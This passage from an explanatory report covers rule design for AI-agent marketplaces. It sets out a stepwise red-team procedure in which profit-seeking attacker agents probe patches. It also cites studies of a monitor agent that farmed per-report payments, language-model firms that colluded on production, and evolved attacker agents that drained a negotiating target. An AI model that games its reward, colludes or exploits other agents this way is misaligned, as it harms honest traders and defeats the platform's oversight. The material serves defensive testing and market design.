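| No eligibility by default | Sellers must show why customers' payments cannot cover their costs | Honest newcomers wait or never apply |
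| Cap payments outside the market | Spend at most $300,000 a month on guarantees | Honest sellers may receive only part of their costs |
| Add a general good-conduct rule | Forbid claims that defeat the guarantee's purpose, besides setting specific limits | Sellers are less certain about what they may do |
| Delay settlement | Hold each guarantee payment for 60 days | Sellers have to finance the gap |
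| Limit trials of new products | Offer a new guarantee to 50 sellers for a month | Useful products arrive later |

Some of these losses are easy to calculate. If the medical translator borrows $5,000 for 60 days at 12 percent a year, the delay costs it about $100. The spending cap can hurt it much more. If 200 overclaiming sellers and 50 honest ones each ask for $5,000, the claims total $1.25 million. The $300,000 budget covers 24 percent of each claim, so the medical translator receives only $1,200. A separate limit for each group of linked accounts would reduce this problem, if the platform could find the links.

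California's experience with batteries shows why a new kind of seller should not automatically get a guarantee designed for a different kind. But a platform that ends automatic eligibility should still apply the guarantee to losses it causes itself, such as those from a faulty instruction to an agent.

The definition of a verified fact also needs care, because a report can be real without adding new evidence. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which traders bet on when datasets would be released and a monitor supplied evidence that helped to settle the bets. When the researchers paid the monitor for each report instead of for new evidence, it kept reporting the same things, and wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated market.

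A good-conduct rule needs enforcement. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated pairs of language models running competing companies that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, with 90 runs under each of three arrangements. Without special rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement. When software checked the market results for signs of coordination and applied penalties from a public rulebook, severe collusion occurred in 5.6 percent of runs. The study tested collusion rather than false claims, which may be harder to detect from public results.

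A marketplace can prevent some losses outright by holding both sides' property until a trade is complete. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated 18 agents that bartered three goods and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. They compared eight arrangements, including reputation scores, contracts with penalties and formal complaints. The most effective was a neutral mediator that could carry out both halves of a trade. They then tried six versions of hostile agents, and the most damaging reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent but did not stop the market from working. A translation platform can hold payment in the same way, but it still has to judge whether the translation is good.

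For early trials, Chen and colleagues recommend capital limits and appeal procedures. A trial can also compare designs, much as Anthropic compared models by running its employee marketplace in four parallel channels. But an exploit worth only $50 in a small trial may attract nobody, then become worth $50,000 after the launch.

### Setting agents to attack the patch

To test a patch properly, the platform has to give the attackers a reason to look for more than the exploit it already knows. A test could follow these steps:

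1. Load the saved copy of the market and install the patch.
2. Give attacking agents the new rules, a realistic budget and a reward equal to their profit.
3. Let them trade repeatedly, keep the most profitable strategies and try variations on them.
4. Check whether the profit came from buyers or from payments outside the market, and whether buyers received anything useful.
5. Run honest agents under the same patch and measure how much trade disappears.
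6. Repair any flaw, then repeat the test with new attackers that use different models.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested the central part of this method in *Profit is the Red Team*. Their attacking agent negotiated with a fixed target, and a search program kept the versions of the attacker's instructions that earned the most. The researchers did not tell the attacker which tricks to use. In one game, two players divided 100 units, and each had costs of 30. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's average profit rose from 20.5 to 65. To earn 65, it had to take 95 units, leaving the target with five units and a loss of 25. Against GPT-5.2, its average profit rose from 20.25 to 39.1.

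Turning the successful attacks into short rules for the target stopped most of them from working, but an attacker trained against the repaired target might find others. These attackers also exploited another agent's decisions, so to test a guarantee, the platform would have to let them submit claims and collect payments under the actual payment formula.

AI systems could also help write the patches. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes that one group of agents draft rules while another looks for ways around them, with the results of each round guiding the next draft. Older methods of automated market design usually assumed that participants had clearly defined goals and a limited set of actions. Language models can work with rules and strategies written in ordinary language, but methods that use them this way are at an early stage. In *Grounding Natural Language for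 Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a model acting as designer could add instructions for the players and change how they communicated, but could not change their payoffs.

Simpler automatic checks can also help. *LegalSim* (2025), which simulates litigation, recommends scanning rules for long chains of steps that increase the other side's burden, and shifting costs to make such chains expensive. A similar scan in a marketplace could look for sequences of orders and cancellations that end with a payment and no delivery.

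The test should include honest agents because a sensible rule can have an unwelcome side effect. *Diagon* told agents which family of models they were dealing with, and trade between families fell sharply without the expected improvement in the quality of work or the agents' wealth. A monitor may still need this information to trace an exploit, but the platform could record it without showing it to traders.

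Patches also need testing together. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, making trading ideally easy raised the overall market score by 0.37 when the researchers did it before other improvements, but did not change the score when they did it last.

### Why passing is not proof

Suppose 300 independent attacks on the new guarantee all fail. With 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, 10,000 attempts a day would produce about 100 successful attacks. This estimate holds only if real attackers resemble the ones in the test, but real attackers may have better models, more money or partners on another platform.

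A test result can also go out of date without any change to the rules. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used records of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games between 13 language models to calculate how the best rules for fairness or efficiency would change when another model became available. The previous best rules were no longer the best after 43 to 53 percent of these releases. A platform should therefore repeat its tests when an important new model appears.

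Banning the model that found the exploit can have unexpected effects. In the same calculations, the regulator sometimes chose different rules just because a new model was available, which helped one side and hurt the other even though neither used the model. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made this more common, raising the rate from 25.0 to 40.6 percent in bargaining games where the goal was fairness.

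### The case for doing less

Every check discourages some honest trade. A review that costs the platform $50 makes little sense for a $20 claim, and a small seller may give up before completing the paperwork. The platform could leave a minor exploit alone if the repair would cost more than the losses, but it should limit the total payout in case other agents copy the method. Frequent patches also make it harder for sellers to plan. Chen and colleagues would change rules between contracts, on a public schedule, and prefer fixed rules where adaptive ones bring no benefit. An emergency freeze has to be an exception to that schedule.

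A platform could also abuse broad powers. It could call a successful strategy an exploit because it reduces the platform's fees, or freeze a seller that competes with the platform's own service. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) simulated a platform that pursued its own interests and adjusted to regulation, and advised caution about some interventions. Tests of a new rule should therefore cover the platform's response as well as the sellers'.

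*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a safeguard for agent marketplaces, which is to separate the people who write the rules from those who decide cases. Another safeguard is a monitor that can challenge the platform. PJM tried to limit its monitor's right to file complaints against PJM, but FERC rejected the proposal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Denies PJM's Effort to Limit Authority of its Independent Market Monitor* (2019). A private marketplace has no regulator like FERC, so its contracts would have to let the monitor and the sellers take disputes to an outside arbitrator.

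Some apparent exploits are evidence that a price is wrong. Enron's Fat Boy trades used false schedules, but they also showed that traders wanted to sell at the real-time price. CAISO later allowed this through virtual bidding. In the translation market, suppose the platform pays $3 per document regardless of length. Agents accept two-page letters that cost them $1 and refuse twenty-page contracts that cost them $10. If the platform banned refusals, sellers would lose $7 on each contract, and many would leave. If it instead paid $0.60 per page, agents would receive $1.20 for the letter and $12 for the contract, so they would have a reason to accept both.
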